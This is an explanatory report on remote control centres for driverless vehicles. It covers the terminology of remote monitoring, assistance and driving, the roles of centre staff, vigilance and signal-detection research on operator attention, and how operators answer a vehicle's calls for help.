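# Remote control centres for driverless vehicles: what operators must be able to do, and how to specify it

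## What a control centre does for a driverless vehicle

A driverless vehicle is a car, shuttle bus or truck that travels on public roads with nobody at the wheel. An automated driving system, meaning the hardware and software on board, does all the driving within stated conditions. Staff in a control centre support a fleet of these vehicles over a wireless link, sometimes from another city or country. They monitor the fleet, respond to the vehicles' requests, permit manoeuvres and talk to passengers. In some services they also drive vehicles remotely, using screens. Anyone who monitors, assists or drives vehicles from a centre is called a remote operator.

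Much of the field's vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. It grades vehicles from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The levels are based on the dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, braking and accelerating, detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres such as lane changes, and using lights and signals so that others notice the vehicle. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs this whole task while it is switched on. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over if something goes wrong. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must handle those problems itself, which allows the vehicle to travel without a driver.

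A Level 4 system works only inside its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its developers designed it for. For example, a domain might cover the mapped streets of a single city, at up to 60 km/h, without snow. When the vehicle reaches the edge of its domain, or a part fails, the system carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre. This brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash.

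Stopping deals with the danger, but the passenger still has to get home, the car may be holding up a bus, and nobody on board can drive it away. Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025) compare this with aviation in *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned*, a study for the American research organisation MITRE based partly on visits to working control centres. A pilot who talks to a control tower is in the cockpit and can override the automation, whereas a driverless car has no such person, so whoever helps must work from what the vehicle's sensors transmit.

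In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that run driverless vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven rely on remote staff and refused to disclose how often those staff step in. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a car needs human help once an hour or once a week. Several companies said that their vehicles go to a minimal risk condition if they cannot reach the centre in time. This is sensible as long as the vehicle can find a safe place to stop without help.

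### Getting past a parked van

For example, a driverless car with one passenger stops behind a delivery van that is blocking its lane on a two-way city street. The van's hazard lights are flashing, and its driver has left with a parcel. The only way past is across the solid centre line and into the oncoming lane.

Remote monitoring means observing data from one or more vehicles without influencing their motion. For example, an operator notices that a car has stood still for two minutes, opens its cameras and sees a van stopped in front with its hazard lights on. The operator's job is to spot the problem, work out its cause and judge whether anyone needs to help, since the van may leave on its own.

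Remote assistance means giving information, advice or permission to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. In J3016 it is an event-driven service, in which a person helps when the system meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can go on. Rudin and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this when the vehicle sends the request. In an approval, the car sends one or more possible routes round an obstacle, such as a van, and the person only has to judge them soundly and pick or confirm one. In an input, the person has to find the gap, judge its width, consider possible oncoming traffic and draw the route, for example by clicking points on the camera image. The car must then follow that route safely or establish that it cannot.

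Remote driving means steering, braking and accelerating the vehicle in real time from elsewhere. To pass a van blocking the lane, for example, the operator watches the video, waits for oncoming traffic to clear, pulls out round the van and returns to the lane, after which the automated driving system takes over again. Under J3016, performing even part of the driving task remotely in real time counts as remote driving. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, reproduces SAE wording that also gives the remote driver the authority to overrule the system. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles per hour. Nearly all the other companies took care to deny that theirs drive at all.

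Several mixed forms of remote operation lie between clicking on a route and steering the vehicle by hand. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, by Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), offers a test for sorting them. The group includes researchers from BASt (Germany's federal road research institute), the technical universities of Munich and Darmstadt, the aerospace centre DLR, and industry. The paper divides the vehicle's processing into three stages. At the Sense stage, software turns camera and laser data into a model of where the car is, what objects surround it and where they will move. At the Plan stage, it chooses a behaviour (wait or overtake), then a path, then a speed along that path. At the Act stage, a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake.

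One way to distinguish remote assistance from remote driving is by the stage at which the vehicle processes the human's input. Telling the vehicle that a van is parked rather than queuing for a light is input at the Sense stage, and telling it to overtake the van is input at the Plan stage. In both cases the person is assisting, because the system still executes the driving task and can check or replan what it receives. Turning a steering wheel that moves the car's wheels is input at the Act stage, so the person is driving.

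The equipment on the operator's desk does not determine whether the operator is driving the vehicle or assisting it. Shi and colleagues imagine a car that has stopped because its software has classified a shadow as an obstacle. An operator holds the steering wheel straight and presses the pedal, but the software treats this only as confirmation that the way is clear, so the operator has assisted. An operator can also drive with a mouse. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes waypoint guidance, in which the operator clicks points and the vehicle plans its own speed and may deviate from the line. In a variant, each point carries a speed and the vehicle follows the result strictly. The survey classes waypoint guidance as assistance and the variant as driving, and the 2026 criterion gives the same answer if the finished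 trajectory goes straight to the controller. The two can look alike on screen, but at the van, an operator who also sets the speed has to time the gap in the oncoming traffic because the vehicle will not replan.

Remote assistance can include a duty to monitor the vehicle. Shi and colleagues hold that a person need not watch an assisted manoeuvre as long as the vehicle stays inside its operational design domain. Once the assistant's input takes the vehicle somewhere its own processing would not have taken it, the system can no longer avoid collisions reliably, and continuous monitoring becomes mandatory. Crossing a solid line is a common example of temporarily extending the domain in this way. The assistant who approves the route round the van may therefore have to keep watching until the car is back in its lane, ready to stop it, even though on paper the vehicle is doing all the driving.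 A job description that lists only route approval would omit this duty.

Stopping a car is also hard to classify. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, use the term remote intervention for commands that directly change a vehicle's movement, status or visibility without steering it. Examples are ordering a halt, releasing the vehicle to start or continue, switching off the automated driving system and sounding the horn. If the van drives away, the car may stay in its minimal risk condition until somebody releases it. Releasing it takes a single click, but the person has to know why the car stopped and be sure that the reason has gone.

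### The same words for different jobs

Common usage is less consistent than these definitions, especially for "teleoperation", a word J3016 avoids for that reason. *Remote Operations and Perspectives for CCAM*, a conference abstract by Alkim and Oehl (2025), uses "remote management operations" as the umbrella term and "teleoperation" to mean remote driving. The 2026 framework, which Oehl co-authored, uses "teleoperation" as the umbrella term.

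Definitions also change between editions. In 2022 BSI, the British standards body, defined remote operation as any functions that support managing a fleet, whether or not they relate to driving. The 2023 edition of its *Connected and automated mobility. Vocabulary* defined it as monitoring, assistance and driving. That edition, which BSI withdrew in March 2025, included information for passengers and other road users in remote assistance. Rudin and colleagues expressly exclude this from their definition.

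The order to stop a moving car shows how far the disagreement goes.

| Source | Where an operator's order to stop belongs |
|---|---|
| Majstorović and colleagues | Remote monitoring, which allows very limited intervention |
| BSI, 2023 wording | Outside remote assistance, if the order is an immediate safety-critical intervention |
| Wolf and colleagues | Remote intervention, grouped with remote driving under "remote control" |
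| Rudin and colleagues | Remote assistance, as a "request" that the person initiates |
| Shi and colleagues | Apparently remote assistance on the operator's own initiative; their example is deactivating a defective vehicle |

Organisations use the title "remote assistant" differently, so a training course for remote assistants may or may not include practising an emergency stop or learning to calm a frightened passenger. The safe way to specify the job is to list the commands a person can send and the things that person must notice, rather than rely on the title. The industry has begun to work on a common language, and in August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published a voluntary best practice with shared terminology for training and qualifying remote assistants (AVSC, 2026).

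The label matters because companies use it to argue about responsibility. Under AVSC's earlier guidance, from 2023, remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions such as the dynamic driving task. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, rejects the inference that assistants therefore have no safety role. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, he argues that recognising an object or reading a traffic light is part of the dynamic driving task, and that there would be no point in asking an assistant for the answer if it could not change what the vehicle does. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues had already noted in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (2021) that J3016 lists classifying objects as an example of assistance, even though classification is part of the task that the automated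 system is supposed to perform alone.

An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 supports Koopman's view. Koopman (2026) recounts in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* that a Waymo robotaxi approached a stopped school bus, and a remote assistant was asked whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered incorrectly, and the robotaxi drove past the bus's extended stop sign. Yet in the following months, all seven companies assured Markey's office that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a wrong answer can matter. Rudin and colleagues argue more cautiously that a company should treat remote assistance as safety-critical until it has evidence to the contrary.

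### Who works in the centre

Wolf and colleagues divide the main work between two roles. The remote operator handles one vehicle at a time and does the assisting, the driving and most of the intervening. The fleet manager, a kind of dispatcher, oversees many vehicles, adjusts routes and schedules, monitors battery charge and passes individual problems to the remote operator. The roles are separate because, as Dix and colleagues argued, understanding one vehicle's surroundings takes too much attention for a person to oversee a fleet at the same time. In a small fleet one person might hold both roles, and a fleet manager who takes charge of a vehicle becomes its remote operator at that moment. German law divides the work differently and gives the power to deactivate a vehicle or approve its manoeuvres to a separate legal role, the Technical Supervision.

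In their model, an ordinary day begins with a field operator on site, who unplugs the vehicle, checks that it is roadworthy and switches on its sensors. The fleet manager then tells the remote operator that the vehicle is ready. The remote operator connects, activates the automated driving system, releases the vehicle, watches it set off and disconnects. From then on only the fleet manager monitors it, until a problem like the van requires the remote operator again. If neither a release nor an alternative manoeuvre gets the vehicle moving, the remote operator deactivates it, and the field operator travels out to remove it from the road. The model is based on the literature and expert discussion, and its designers say that tests on real roads must still confirm it.

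Rudin and colleagues found that most existing centres had expanded from one-to-one teleoperation by adding roles as needs arose, and that some companies staff large parts of them through contractors. Passenger support is commonly a separate function. Its staff talk to riders about destinations, seat belts and medical emergencies, and in some centres they also speak to police and fire crews. If a van blocks the car, they explain the delay to the passenger while a colleague works on the route. If the car scrapes the van, the centre must also respond to the incident, which may mean dealing with emergency services and passengers at once and then tracing the cause.

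A driverless service also needs technical staff. Some work at the depot or in local recovery teams, which a distant centre cannot replace. Others may work remotely, for instance deciding whether a warning light should end a trip or can wait until the vehicle's next maintenance. Koopman counts six roles in all (operator, supervisor, decider, responder, standby and maintainer), each with on-site and remote versions. The supervisor has to notice problems unprompted, whereas the decider waits for the vehicle to send a question. Standby is the easiest role to forget in a staffing plan. The person on call has no vehicle to deal with but must still be alert enough to take on one of the other roles within the time the service allows.

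## Watching vehicles when little happens

A fleet manager may watch twenty driverless cars for two hours, or even a whole shift, without seeing anything wrong. The job is to notice the exception, such as a car that has stopped at a green light and has not asked for help. Psychologists call this vigilance. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. The paper distinguishes vigilance from the busier kind of attention needed to drive through rush-hour traffic. A driver in that traffic has something to respond to every few seconds.

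### The first half hour

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his laboratory version of their work, observers spent two hours watching a pointer like a clock hand move round a blank white background in regular steps, and reported its occasional double steps. Their accuracy dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly until the end, a decline researchers now call the vigilance decrement. When observers instead did two half-hour watches with a half-hour rest between them, they recovered fully during the rest.

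Later studies mostly also found that performance drops steeply at first, then levels off. Hemmerich and colleagues caution that this curve describes a group average, which individuals rarely follow. Many studies also publish only one average for the whole watch, which hides when the decline happens. Half an hour is therefore a sensible planning figure for a team but a poor prediction for an individual operator.

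### Overloaded or bored

Researchers disagree about the cause. According to the resource-depletion view, the observer has to keep making difficult discriminations, which uses up limited mental resources faster than they refill. In support of this, harder monitoring tasks produce larger decrements, and lack of sleep makes them worse. According to the mind-wandering view, the work is too dull, and attention drifts to the observer's own thoughts. In support of this view, people sometimes do worse on an undemanding watch than when they also have a second task, they report more stray thoughts as time goes on, and they improve when the task becomes more varied.

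Resource-control theory is an attempt to reconcile the two. It assumes that the supply of mental resources stays constant and that mind-wandering is the mind's normal state, but that executive control, the capacity to hold attention on a chosen task, weakens over a watch. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* reports a test of this in which vigilance and executive control declined together, although Hemmerich and colleagues describe the correlation between such declines as relatively small.

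The dispute matters in practice because the remedies conflict: people exhausted by watching need fewer vehicles to look at, while people bored by it need more to do. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one experiment in which both an easy and a demanding task produced a marked decline and a moderately difficult one produced none, but this result does not always replicate. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause of the decrement as a central open problem after more than 75 years of research. Rest breaks are reasonable on either account, and a moderate workload is a good guess.

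### Seeing less or flagging less

An operator who misses more hazards late in a shift may have become worse at seeing them or more reluctant to raise the alarm. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these two causes.

Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 short clips from the fleet's cameras in a shift, and two of them show a real hazard. At the start of the shift, the operator flags 90% of hazards (the hit rate) and wrongly flags 2% of harmless clips (the false alarm rate). At those rates, the 1,000 clips would produce on average 1.8 hits and about 20 false alarms. When hazards are this rare, even a good operator's flags are mostly false alarms.

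The theory assumes that each clip gives the observer some amount of evidence of danger. For harmless clips the amounts form a bell curve around a low average, and for hazardous clips they form a bell curve around a higher one. The curves overlap, and the observer flags any clip whose evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold, and a higher c means a more cautious observer. Both follow from the two rates:

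d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. It is 1.28 for 90% and −2.05 for 2%, so d′ is about 3.3 and c about 0.39. Suppose that later in the shift the hit rate falls to 75% and the false alarm rate to 0.4%.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Hits per 1,000 clips | False alarms per 1,000 clips | d′ | c |
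|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 2% | 1.8 | 20 | 3.3 | 0.39 |
| Late | 75% | 0.4% | 1.5 | 4 | 3.3 | 0.99 |

The operator can tell hazards from harmless scenes as well as before, but now wants more evidence before flagging a hazard. If hits had fallen to 75% while false alarms stayed at 2%, d′ would have dropped to about 2.7, meaning the operator had become worse at telling the two apart.

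The later setting misses a hazard every two shifts instead of every five. It still feels like an improvement to the operator, who makes four needless checks instead of twenty and finds that more than a quarter of the flags are genuine instead of one in twelve.

Whether that is a bad trade-off depends on how much worse a missed hazard is than a false alarm. In the theory, a threshold is the best one available when e^(d′ × c) equals the odds against a hazard (here 499 to 1) divided by the number of times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The early setting is best if a miss is about 140 times as bad as a false alarm, and the late setting is best if it is only about 19 times as bad. An operator who drifts from the early setting to the late one is acting as though missed hazards had become about a seventh as serious, even though nobody decided this.

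A manager could not see this drift in ordinary records. With two hazards a shift, it would take about a hundred shifts to tell a 90% hit rate from a 75% one with reasonable confidence. This is one reason some organisations plant artificial events.

Some researchers now argue that much of the classic decrement is a shift in caution of this kind. In one study that Hemmerich and colleagues review, observers also lost sensitivity, but later studies using the same method linked the decline reliably only to caution and to lapses, moments when attention fails altogether. The cause of the decline determines how much a refresher course can help control-centre operators. Teaching them to recognise hazards may raise d′, but it gives them no reason to lower their threshold and does not prevent lapses.

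### How rarity makes people cautious

Rarity alone can raise the threshold for reporting a hazard, even in a short session. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed 16 licensed drivers third-of-a-second clips of real dashcam footage and asked whether each contained a hazard that would require a response. Half the clips did in one session, and only 4% in the other. The drivers missed 18% of the hazards when they were common and 40% when they were rare, while false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell hazards from safe scenes, hardly changed, but their threshold, measured as c, rose from 0.24 to 0.99.

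In a further experiment with 32 new participants, hazards appeared in either 10% or 1% of clips. Participants missed 37% of the hazards at the higher rate and 57% at the lower. The 57% figure is rough because each person saw only five hazards in that session, so one miss changed a person's score by 20 points. The researchers warned half of the participants in advance that people overlook rare events and told them to guard against it, but the warning made no significant difference.

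Feedback had a larger effect. In the first experiment, a message after every clip told drivers whether their answer was correct. When the researchers removed these messages for another group, the gap almost closed, and drivers missed 27% of rare hazards and 24% of common ones. Constant feedback on harmless clips probably teaches people that most of their alarms are false. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that ordinary drivers learn the same thing each time they brake for nothing. A fleet manager would learn it too, whenever a suspicious-looking car turns out to be waiting for a pedestrian.

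Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, tested whether people also miss the most dangerous hazards more often when they are rare. They combined the same results with danger ratings that 48 other drivers had given each clip. People missed fewer of the hazards in the most dangerous quarter, but when they received full feedback they still missed these at least twice as often at 4% prevalence as at 50%. The effect shrank for this quarter when people could correct their answers, so some of the misses were probably slips of the finger.

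These participants were online volunteers judging brief glimpses, and a trained operator can look at a scene for longer, so the exact miss rates will not carry over to a control centre. The reluctance to report hazards probably will, since a well-run fleet should meet serious hazards much less often than once in a hundred clips.

### Why good automation makes a poor watch

People also stop checking systems that seem to work without them. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a flight simulation over four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine detected malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others.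 After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine varied in reliability.

The same researchers found that people given only the monitoring task detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Complacency in this sense arises when people have competing tasks and take attention away from the part of the work that has been behaving predictably. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and novices show complacency and that simple practice does not remove it.

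This is awkward for the fleet manager, who in Wolf and colleagues' scheme also monitors the infrastructure and handles vehicles' error messages. These duties may relieve boredom, but they also draw attention away from cars that have run without trouble for a month and may still go wrong.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automation tends to create jobs like this, using examples from process plants and flight decks. Designers regard people as unreliable, so they automate every task they can. They leave people the tasks they could not automate, along with the duty to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring for unlikely faults.

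If the alarm fails, the operator probably will not notice, because people stop checking a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring a written log does not solve this, she observed, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Even a fully alert operator cannot verify the computer's decisions as it makes them. The designers installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. When a remote operator sees a car brake on an apparently empty road, the car may have made a mistake, or its sensors may have picked up something that the cameras do not show.

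Bainbridge also described the job as very boring but very responsible, with no chance for the operator to gain or keep the skills that the responsibility requires. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the largest investment in training. As a fleet improves, each operator handles fewer real events, so the experience that used to come with the job has to come from a simulator.

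Her argument has an exception that applies to road vehicles. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she wrote, the system should do so automatically. A driverless car that detects a fault, stops in a parking bay and calls the centre does not need a constant watcher. The case for a watcher rests on faults the car does not detect and on stops in places where stopping is dangerous.

### Whether the laboratory exaggerates

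Critics have long argued that the experiments themselves cause the vigilance decrement. Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, argues that researchers create it by making people keep a watch they would never choose. A volunteer watching a pointer on a blank background loses nothing by missing a double jump. Real operators have reasons to care, and many can set their own pace.

The largest test of this comes from medicine. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England, which 360 specialists had examined in their normal work. About 1% of the women had cancer. The researchers compared cases by their position in a session, counting from the specialist's last break of 20 minutes or more. Over 200 consecutive cases, or roughly two hours, cancer detection did not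 decline. The share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because specialists raised fewer false alarms.

The researchers could rule out that easier cases came later, because in part of the data two specialists had read the same batch in opposite orders, and both became faster and recalled fewer women as they went on. So the specialists' threshold rose with time, as in the worked example, but without a measurable increase in missed cancers. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues summarise, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases and cancer detections by 5%. How many detections are lost when the threshold rises depends on where it stood to begin with.

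A second test comes from airports, where European rules limit continuous X-ray screening of cabin bags to 20 minutes. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, think that the limit derives from vigilance research and not from studies of baggage screening. For four months they let 22 screeners at an international airport work for up to 60 minutes while 19 others kept to the usual 20. They measured the hit rate with images of prohibited items that the software inserts into X-ray images of real bags. The hit rate stayed stable when the flow of bags was light or average, but when the flow was heavy, screeners sped up and their hit rate fell as the session went on.

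The researchers suggest extending the limit to 30 or 40 minutes. They have less data on the second half hour because the longer sessions averaged only 35 minutes. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had already found in *Why stop after 20 minutes?* that screeners kept up their performance over 60 minutes of a simulated task with or without breaks, although those who worked without breaks reported more distress.

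The objection therefore shows that not every inspection job makes people fail after half an hour. It is weaker for fleet monitoring, because the two jobs differ in a way that probably explains much of the result. A mammogram reader sees a separate case about every 36 seconds, must give a verdict on each one, and decides when to move on and when to rest. A person watching a fleet sees a continuous picture that requires no verdict, and the vehicles set the pace.

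Radar surveillance is closer to that work, but the evidence is limited and mixed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only two real-world studies. A brief wartime report described performance declining after 30 minutes for operators looking for submarines and after 45 minutes for those looking for aircraft. A later study of 16 radar operators, with simulated targets mixed into live air traffic, found no decline. In reply to Hancock, Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies of automated driving in which people get worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions. A company that wants to rely on continuous human watching would have to show that its own operators can do it.

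### What selection, training and job design can each change

Choosing the right people can help somewhat. People differ in how well they find rare targets, and researchers can partly predict who will do well, as the title of *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* indicates. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, report that periodic feedback reduces the vigilance decrement by an amount that depends on a person's cognitive ability. Even a well-chosen operator varies from day to day. Hemmerich and colleagues list lack of sleep and working at the wrong time of day for one's body clock among the factors that worsen vigilance, and both depend on the rota.

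Training should help operators tell hazards from normal delays on a fleet camera, but it has a poor record of stopping people from missing targets because they are rare. A warning failed to do so in the dashcam experiment. One research group tried seven remedies in visual search, including pairs of searchers and enforced slower answers. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped searchers detect more of the rare ones. The bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they had only made searchers more willing to report a target. Remote operators may still benefit, since a needless look at a camera takes seconds.

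The larger gains have to come from changing the task, above all by having software watch continuously and call a person when something needs judgement. If an alert system in the worked example matched the operator's early-shift performance of 90% hits and 2% false alarms, it would pass on about 22 of the 1,000 clips, nearly two of them real hazards. The operator would then see a hazard in one clip in 12 instead of one in 500, and would have a definite question to answer each time. In the dashcam experiments, people missed far fewer hazards at 10% prevalence than at 1%.

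The tenth of hazards that the system fails to flag never reaches the operator, and ten false alerts for every real one may lead the operator to take alerts less seriously. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that people who heard a warning just as a hazard appeared took 0.28 seconds on average to respond when every trial contained a hazard, and 1.67 seconds when only half did, although the two experiments differed in other ways as well. Unlike a bored person's, the software's threshold for flagging a hazard does not rise as a shift goes on. Engineers can also choose that threshold openly, record it and change it.

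The form of an alert can also affect operators' situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what will come next. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people supervised ground vehicles and aircraft under hazardous conditions. Alerts they could feel, with or without a visual signal, gave them better situation awareness than visual alerts alone and did not increase their workload. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, found that a visual alert from an automated vehicle reduced unnecessary interventions by remote operators. This is a gain only if necessary interventions do not also fall, so an evaluation of any alert has to count both. An operator who has been doing something else must still work out what is happening after the alert arrives.

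Bainbridge asked who notices when an alarm fails. The equipment needs to do this, and she called one solution "alarms on alarms". In a control centre, each vehicle could send a regular signal, with an alert if it stops, so that operators don't take silence to mean all is well. She also asked that automatic systems fail obviously, and warned that good control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late. For example, a car might keep correcting for a slipping steering sensor, so the software should report the size of its corrections as well as its failures.

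Operators will still have to do some watching, and breaks and rotation help most with this. The complacency experiment suggests rotating people between tasks instead of giving them several at once. Twenty minutes of monitoring followed by a spell on passenger calls should do less harm than an hour of both together. The screening studies support capping the flow of cases and giving staff some say over when they stop. They also suggest a better way to do routine checks of vehicles that have raised no alert: the operator could look at a short batch of clips at their own pace and answer yes or no to each, instead of watching a wall of live video. Nobody appears to have tested this with driverless fleets, and the answers would need checking for the same drift towards caution.

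Some developers would also monitor the operators themselves. The *Final Report* from SAFER, a Swedish traffic safety centre, describes its preliminary study of whether the camera systems that detect drowsy or distracted drivers could do the same for remote operators. Such a system could detect that an operator has stopped looking at the screen, but it would help much less with the late-shift operator in the worked example, who is looking at the right clip and has decided that it is probably nothing.

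## Answering a vehicle's call for help

When software monitors the driving, an operator's work begins when a vehicle sends a request for help to the centre. For example, a car might stop behind a delivery van because its software can't find a way past without crossing a solid line. An operator must then notice the request, accept it, find out what is happening in a street they may never have seen, decide what the car should do, reply, check that the reply worked and record the case.

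In Wolf and colleagues' scheme, a car that carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre sends the request automatically. It then stays stopped, with its automated driving system still on, until the operator releases it, enters an alternative manoeuvre or deactivates it. If entering a manoeuvre fails, perhaps because the connection is poor, the car stays where it is and the operator has to choose again.

Human-factors researchers at the University of Nottingham identified 21 situations in which a driverless car might need a person's help, and analysed eight of them with operator sequence diagrams. These diagrams have a column for each party (here the computer systems, the passenger, the remote operator and outsiders such as recovery crews) and arrows showing how one party's action leads to another's. One analyst drew the first versions, two experts on automated vehicles drew their own, and the group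 merged them.

Their counts for the eight situations add up to 83 tasks for remote operators. In 57 of these the operator instructs a vehicle or reorganises the fleet, and in 23 the operator helps passengers or people at the scene. Only two are remote driving, and one is monitoring. The blocked path, the situation most like the van's, requires eleven tasks. Because the events are imagined, the counts do not show how long a task takes or how important it is. The imagined passengers also do everything the operator asks.

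### Noticing the request and taking it on

The operator must first notice a request while doing something else, then judge whether it should interrupt that work. The typical error is to miss the request, as several people did in a simulator study by the Swedish research institute RISE and the truck maker Scania. In that study, *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles* (Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues, 2023), 15 Scania employees each looked after ten simulated trucks travelling between two freight hubs. They had to keep the trucks evenly spaced and deal with five events, including a puddle that the sensors could not interpret and a bathtub across the road.

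Each alarm came with a sound and a banner at the top of the screen. The banner vanished after a few seconds to avoid distracting busy participants, but an entry in a list stayed until the participant acknowledged it. The researchers concluded that alarms need to stand out more and that the operator should have to confirm each one.

Participants also wanted the system to show them when an alarm justified dropping their current task. Urgency depends partly on where the vehicle has stopped. A truck stuck at the entrance to a hub soon holds up other trucks, and a car stopped behind a van on a bus route should come before one waiting in a parking bay. The study was exploratory, and 11 of the 15 participants worked on developing automated or remotely operated vehicles, so it cannot show how often ordinary operators would miss an alarm.

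Accepting the request makes one person responsible for it. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, timed this step at the German aerospace centre DLR. Their 34 participants, aged 23 to 31, met the professional criteria that German law sets for the Technical Supervision role. All had a bachelor's or master's degree in fields such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering.

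Each participant sat at a desk with seven screens and answered three kinds of request from a simulated vehicle. In the first, the vehicle had stopped at a puddle because its software could not interpret the reflections of buildings in the water, and the participant had to clear it to proceed. In the second, a parked vehicle blocked the lane, and the participant had to click waypoints through the oncoming lane. In the third, the road ahead was closed, and the participant had to pick a new route. To imitate the other demands of the job, the researchers repeated the requests while participants listened to a digit every five seconds and said whether it matched the previous digit or, in a harder version, the digit two places back.

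On average, participants accepted a request six to eight seconds after it appeared, and the listening tasks did not slow them down. But they were sitting in front of the screen and knew that every trial would include a request. An operator who is on the phone to a passenger might take longer, or might accept the request quickly and then leave the car waiting.

### Building a picture from nothing

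The operator now needs situation awareness. The most widely used definition comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who divides it into three levels. At the first level, perception, the operator notices the van, its hazard lights, the solid line, a cyclist coming up behind and a bus in the distance. At the second, comprehension, the operator works out what these mean for the task. The van has no driver, so waiting may not help, and the cyclist matters because the car is about to pull out. At the third, projection, the operator predicts that the bus will reach the van before the car can get past.

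Each level depends on the one below, but a person can see everything and still misunderstand it. For example, a crowd drifting across the road may look much the same on camera as a crowd gathered round an injured person. A driver may edge slowly through the drifting crowd, but should wait or find another way if the crowd has gathered round someone injured.

Endsley described situation awareness as something people build up over the course of a mission, with feedback from their environment. In 2021 a group of psychologists objected that a remote operator joins partway through, without knowing what came before, and lacks that feedback. A driver sitting behind the van would have seen the courier walk off with a parcel, felt the car brake and heard the bus. The operator sees the street on a screen, which gives weaker cues to depth, hears little or nothing, and feels no motion. Some remote operators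 have said that the work feels like a game, which may make the danger to people at the scene seem less real.

The psychologists claimed that when an operator starts with no knowledge of the situation, their awareness differs from a driver's, takes longer to form and needs its own research. They did not claim that the remote view is worse in every respect. An operator may have cameras facing in all directions, data from laser sensors and reports from other cars in the fleet, none of which an ordinary driver has.

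Studies of drivers and of people watching road videos give a rough minimum for how long a remote operator needs to understand a vehicle's situation. Video viewers needed 7 to 20 seconds to reproduce the positions of the cars on a three-lane road, and 20 seconds or more to judge their relative speeds. Drivers taking back control from a partly automated car typically need 3 to 8 seconds, but they are already in the car and have some idea of the traffic.

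The closest evidence for remote operators comes from field trials of semi-autonomous off-road vehicles, reported by Scholtz and colleagues in 2004. Operators took about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle told them its planned route had failed, compared with about 162 seconds when it could not give a cause. Problems without a known cause may have been harder, so the message may not account for the whole difference. Even so, a specific request such as "lane blocked by stationary van" is likely to save more time than practice at interpreting a message such as "perception error".

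The typical error at this step is to act on an incomplete picture. For example, the operator sees a clear gap beside the van and approves the route without checking for the cyclist. Operators can also misunderstand what the picture shows. At a robot rescue contest in 2002, an operator turned the robot's camera left for a closer look, forgot to turn it back, and drove the robot into the crowd, thinking the camera was facing forwards. A remote assistant who switches to a rear camera to look for cyclists could make the same mistake, so the software should show the direction of view prominently or return to the front camera automatically.

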